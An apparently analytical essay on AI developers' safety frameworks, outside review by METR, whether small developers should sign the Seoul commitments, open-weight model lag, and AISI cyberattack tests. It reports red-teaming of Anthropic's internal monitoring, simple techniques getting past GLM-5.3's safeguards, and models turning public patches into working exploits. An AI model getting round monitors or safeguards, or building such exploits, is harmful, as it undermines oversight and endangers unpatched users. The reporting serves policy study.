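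Anthropic promised a review about once a year of whether it had followed its main procedures, and noted that nobody had done this for such a policy before. It has since had a good deal of outside scrutiny, but of a different kind. METR (2026) is an adequacy review, which examined whether the argument about risk was sound in a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of its models automating AI research.

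METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives a good idea of what an outsider needs to see. According to the review, METR's staff had a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where private evidence had influenced its conclusions, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

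METR also lists an October 2025 review of OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight gpt-oss models, and a three-week exercise in which a METR staff member attacked some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. The attacker found several new vulnerabilities. None of the smaller signatories took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

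METR ran this exercise as a pilot to assess the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. It stated that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a company has cut the most worrying passages.

Such openness still depends on each company's goodwill. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised to let outsiders write their reports without interference. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI did promise to have independent auditors check that it reported its test results accurately, but it let its own advisory group, leadership or board decide when the audits would happen.

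An outside assessor also has much less power than a bank examiner. A bank cannot ask its examiner to leave, and the regulator the examiner works for can restrict the bank's business. If METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to release, it can warn the developer and perhaps the public, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

### When the builder approves the release

A small company has good reasons to keep its decision-making simple. Magic had 23 employees in 2024, so a committee the size of G42's board would have taken up about a sixth of its staff. One person with clear authority can also act quickly, for example by withdrawing a model the same night a customer finds it leaking private data. Everyone at Cohere knows who is responsible for a release, but an outsider can't tell who is responsible for one at G42.

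The objection to giving Cohere's Chief Scientist the final decision on releases is that a chief scientist's main job is to produce better models. Someone who has spent a year on a model will tend to interpret a doubtful result in its favour, and Cohere's release rule leaves room for this because it forbids only "significant" regressions. The staff who run the tests may also hesitate to give bad news to a senior colleague who wants to launch.

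Leading developers have a weaker form of the same conflict. Anthropic's chief executive approves releases and is also responsible for the company's revenue, and OpenAI's leaders can bypass their own advisers. Even the members of G42's committees work for the group, so adding committees does not remove the conflict. It matters more whether someone with no stake in the launch can stop it, at least until a more senior person has heard both sides.

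A small company could do this without hiring anyone. Cohere, for example, could require a second signature from someone such as its head of security or general counsel, and send any disagreement to a director. That would take a few hours per release. Either signatory could withdraw a model alone in an emergency, so the requirement would not delay withdrawals needed to protect people.

Outside review is a greater burden, and Homewood and colleagues point out that it may be too much for smaller companies because some of the burden is the same however narrow the review is. Staff have to find documents and be interviewed, lawyers have to agree terms, and the reviewer may see secrets worth stealing. A reviewer who depends on one client's fees may also be reluctant to criticise that client.

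In the cheaper, "minimalist" version of the review, a large accounting firm would compare the framework with documents such as organisation charts, and the company would announce only that a review had taken place. At Cohere, such a review could confirm that the Chief Scientist has the authority to approve releases, but would reveal almost nothing about whether the models were safe.

A small company would get more for its money from a reviewer who examined one or two important rules in depth. At Magic, the reviewer could check whether any model had scored above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench and, if so, whether the company had written its evaluations before continuing development. At G42, the reviewer could ask which outside model the staff had used for comparison and repeat the benchmark. At Cohere, the reviewer could compare the safety results of the last two versions and ask who had decided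 that any drop was insignificant. Each check might take a few days, and the company could publish the result in a paragraph without revealing how its models work.

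## Whether voluntary commitments should include developers far behind the frontier

At the Seoul summit, companies that had never trained a model on GPT-4's scale made the same promises as Anthropic and OpenAI. The dispute over whether to include them is mostly about factual questions: how fast dangerous abilities spread from the leaders to other developers, what a model some months behind the frontier can do, and whether signing changes how a small company behaves.

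### Who holds which position

Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the signatures of "leading AI companies from around the world". In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged Zhipu, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish full frameworks, although none of them leads the field and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not sign in Seoul. Eleanor Lightbody, who runs the legal AI company Luminance, told Computer Weekly that smaller companies should take part in the talks because they may be slower to adjust to regulation. Her argument supports consulting these companies, but doesn't go as far as asking them to write frameworks.

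Supporters of a long list can also point to its geographic range. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* sorted the signatories by region, and every company it named outside the United States was one of the smaller ones, so the original list would have been entirely American without them.

Hardly anyone seems to have argued publicly that small developers should not have signed, so the arguments against including them have to be drawn from other debates. The British government, which collected the signatures, planned binding rules for only a few leading developers. Mistral's Arthur Mensch accuses some large companies of using safety fears to shut out smaller ones.

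Jimmy Pham, a spokesman for the Midas Project, said in February 2025 that governments and civil society must stop companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they do not keep. He did not propose limiting who signs, but the more companies sign without being checked, the more of them can benefit from promises they break. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that lawmakers have since built legislation around the voluntary frameworks and left companies to decide what the frameworks contain and to check their own compliance. If so, a company with a weak framework could also face weak legal requirements.

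METR takes a middle position. In its template, it asks developers far behind the frontier to run tests that need few resources now and to take on full duties later. Anthropic leans toward a similar position, advising against unnecessary burdens on smaller developers.

### How long the leaders stay ahead

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the best available measure of how fast abilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

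The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The measure also leaves out the leading companies' unreleased models, so the lag behind their best internal models is longer.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6-7 months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open model at the time was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

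The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar estimate in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained on public questions or chosen their methods to suit them, so the private figure is probably a better estimate of the lag on tasks that developers haven't prepared their models for.

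| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

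All of these figures support the claim that abilities spread within months. Regular results from private tests, run with the same settings on open and closed models, would show how many months. But those results would apply only to the best open models, which most of the smaller signatories do not make.

### Where the smaller signatories' models stand

Of Mistral, Cohere, Naver and G42, only Mistral's distance from the frontier can be estimated with any confidence. Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 is about level with GLM-5.3 at coding and slightly behind other Chinese open models in cybersecurity. The model scored 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Moonshot reported 65.7 per cent for its Kimi K3 generation, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The two companies may have used different settings, but the difference is large. Mistral is probably at least six months behind the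 closed frontier and a few months behind the best open model.

It is harder to tell how far Cohere, Naver and G42 are from the frontier. None of the three appears in the Future of Life Institute's July index, so their models were presumably not near the top of the leaderboard it drew on. Cohere's Terminal-Bench result for Command A+ comes from a different version of the test. Naver's early exit from South Korea's national model project is weak evidence about its models' ability, because the judges also considered how independently each company had built its model. G42's framework requires it to compare its models with outside ones, so the company should already have scores that would show how close its models are to the frontier.

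Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months any of the three lags behind the frontier. Raschka's method would produce one quickly, since it requires only a model's score and the dates when closed models passed that score.

A small model is not necessarily far behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Command A+, which needs two data-centre chips, could be less than a year behind if it were as good as the best models of its size, but it is not known whether it is.

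### What a model some months behind can do

The number of months a developer trails the frontier is a poor measure of danger on its own, because the leaders can improve a great deal in that time. AISI's tests of simulated cyberattacks are the best evidence of what the followers' models can do. One of these tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

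In a simulated attack on AISI's test networks, GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June 2026, reached step 11 on average. NIST reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack at least once, and that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge. AISI's networks have no staff defending them and set off no alarms, so a real attack on a well-run company would be harder.

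The followers' models have since improved. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same while downloadable models had become more capable.

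A lag of a few months can still make a great difference. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one might match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. This projection is rough, and AISI warned in July that the lag it measured could not predict whether open models would repeat the leaders' latest jumps.

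Models from developers behind the frontier can already do harm outside simulations. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified what each fix repaired and built working attacks against six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computation each. A victim only had to load a web page. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers target anyone who has not yet installed it.

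Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Zhipu, but other results are consistent with this finding. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it.

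This is strong evidence for seeking commitments from Zhipu and other developers of the best open models, but much weaker evidence for seeking them from Cohere, Naver or G42. An attacker who can download GLM-5.3 has no reason to prefer a less capable model, so a general-purpose model well below the best open one adds almost no danger.

Specialised models are the exception. Naver's planned model for cyberattack, a G42 tool for designing proteins or a Magic model that can read a whole operating system at once might each do one dangerous thing better than anything available for download. To find out, someone would have to test whether the new model gives an attacker anything that the best downloadable one doesn't, as the start-up Reflection tried to do for Beam.

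Developers behind the frontier can still give defenders valuable time by delaying the release of their weights, although *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open models have already made it pointless to debate restricting a few closed ones. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models with similar abilities became widely available. If Moonshot had waited another 30 days to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag at release would have been 94 days instead of 64.

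### Whether signing changes what a company does

The eight signatories with the most computing power all had a document on METR's list by March 2025, if xAI's draft counts. Only four of the other twelve did. Magic had written its policy before it signed, so the Seoul commitments prompted at most three of the smaller companies' frameworks.

Zhipu signed the commitments in Seoul but published no framework, and it released what was then the most capable open model for cyberattacks with weak safeguards. Moonshot never signed, but before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it measured how well the model could write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability, which it described in what Maier calls "a frank account". The model's results in AISI's tests indicate that the reduction had limits. Two cases are limited evidence, but they show that signing was neither sufficient nor necessary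 for a developer to take precautions.

The list of signatories also left out important developers. It includes three Chinese companies, but not Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. A list based on developers' ability instead of geography would have included them before 01.AI or the Technology Innovation Institute.

Some evidence supports the concern that unkept promises teach companies they can break promises without consequence. No signatory has lost its place on the official list, and the six that published nothing suffered no penalty beyond bad reviews. It is less clear that companies learned from this, since several of the six had other likely reasons for publishing nothing. The British government could fairly test this by spending an afternoon marking each signatory on the official page as "published" or "not published", then seeing whether the missing documents appear.

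The evidence gives less support to the worry that weak frameworks dilute the standard. Anthropic and OpenAI loosened some of their rules, but they cited what competitors might build, not the thinness of Cohere's or Naver's frameworks. A release like GLM-5.3 may well meet the conditions under which OpenAI can adjust its safeguards. Developers behind the frontier can therefore weaken the leaders' rules through their releases, which is one of the better arguments for seeking commitments from those close enough to the frontier to have this effect.

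Another argument for including these developers is that safety habits are easier to build early. G42 now has committees that can stop a project, which fits this argument, but Naver dropped its quarterly reviews within about two years. A proper test would compare companies that wrote a framework long before they neared the frontier with companies that did not, to see which had adequate safeguards sooner once they got there. That test isn't possible yet, because none of the four smaller companies with a complete framework is known to have come close to the frontier since writing it. Zhipu and Mistral came closer, but without a complete framework.

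### What a small company would have to spend

Critics are right that some safety work, such as laboratory trials with 150 people, costs far more than a start-up can afford, but start-ups can afford some tests. AISI estimates that one full attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460.

The expensive parts of testing are building the simulated network and paying people who can interpret the result. A government institute could cover most of that cost by lending its networks to small developers or running the tests for them. A small firm would then mainly need to commit a few days of staff time to each important release. The argument over paperwork would be easy to settle if several firms recorded the hours they spent on their frameworks and tests, but none of the smaller signatories appears to have published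 those hours.

### Whom the later rules cover

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to cover fewer companies than the Seoul commitments did. The EU's AI Act, much like the Seoul footnote, defines the capabilities of concern as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of such models must assess and reduce severe risks, and can follow the safety chapter of the code of practice to show that they do. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties.

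California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Only developers above that threshold that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. Those with less revenue must still publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

The decree that implements South Korea's AI Basic Act also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the law's safety duties, along with conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is. The law's separate rules on "high-impact" uses have no such threshold, which is why they shaped Naver's new framework.

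The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, so it covers whoever signs it. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) named six companies that had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

| Rule | Cut-off for the main safety duties | Smaller signatories inside |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | More than 10²⁵ operations | Mistral; Zhipu if it offers its largest models in the EU; Inflection AI is about on the line |
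| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in revenue | None known |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus further conditions | None known |
| White House accord | Signature: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI | None |

The entries for the EU rest on Epoch AI's estimates from mid-2025, and newer models could change them. In California, computation matters more than revenue. Naver, IBM and Samsung each have annual revenue well over $500 million, but none has a model known to be near 10²⁶ operations. Mistral's 3,800 chips, running at 10²⁵ operations a month, would need about ten months to reach that figure. Magic, which is based in San Francisco, would need about a year with the 8,000 chips it had in 2024, and even then would probably have only the lighter duties.

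For Cohere, Naver, G42 and most of the others, the Seoul commitments are therefore still the only one of these instruments under which they are expected to produce a framework on severe risks. This could be a reason to keep these companies on the list, or a sign that four sets of officials thought them not worth covering.

However, the cut-offs are a poor guide to danger among followers. Developers estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters a model uses per token times the number of tokens it trains on. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Suppose a hypothetical company, Larkfield, trains a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below all three legal cut-offs even if the model has a trillion parameters in total. Larkfield could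 then train it further for cyberattacks at a small additional cost.

Naver's planned attack model may be a real example. If Naver's 4,000 committed chips are about as fast as Mistral's, they would need more than nine months to reach South Korea's computation cut-off, so the model would probably fall outside the law's safety duties even though it is intended for attack. Comparing computation with results in AISI's cyber tests across several dozen models would show how often such cases occur.

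### Duties that grow with ability

The evidence fits the middle view best, but "far behind" covers two groups that need different treatment. Zhipu and Mistral trail the closed frontier, but their models are close to the best open ones. It is reasonable to ask them for serious tests before each release, because they help determine what every attacker can download. A general-purpose developer well below the best open model could publish just one page with its test scores, the name of the downloadable model it compared itself with, and a commitment to do more if it catches up or builds a specialised model in a dangerous field.

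California law applies a version of this idea by setting two levels of duty based on revenue and computation. Test results would be a better basis because they better indicate what an attacker could do. However, companies could manipulate them more easily, so someone outside the company would have to repeat some of the tests.

The duties would have to keep up with the release schedule. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and stalled at about step 11 of AISI's simulated attack. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, could build complete exploits on its own. A company that reviewed its models every six months could have published GLM-5.3 before its next review, and it could not have taken the weights back afterwards.
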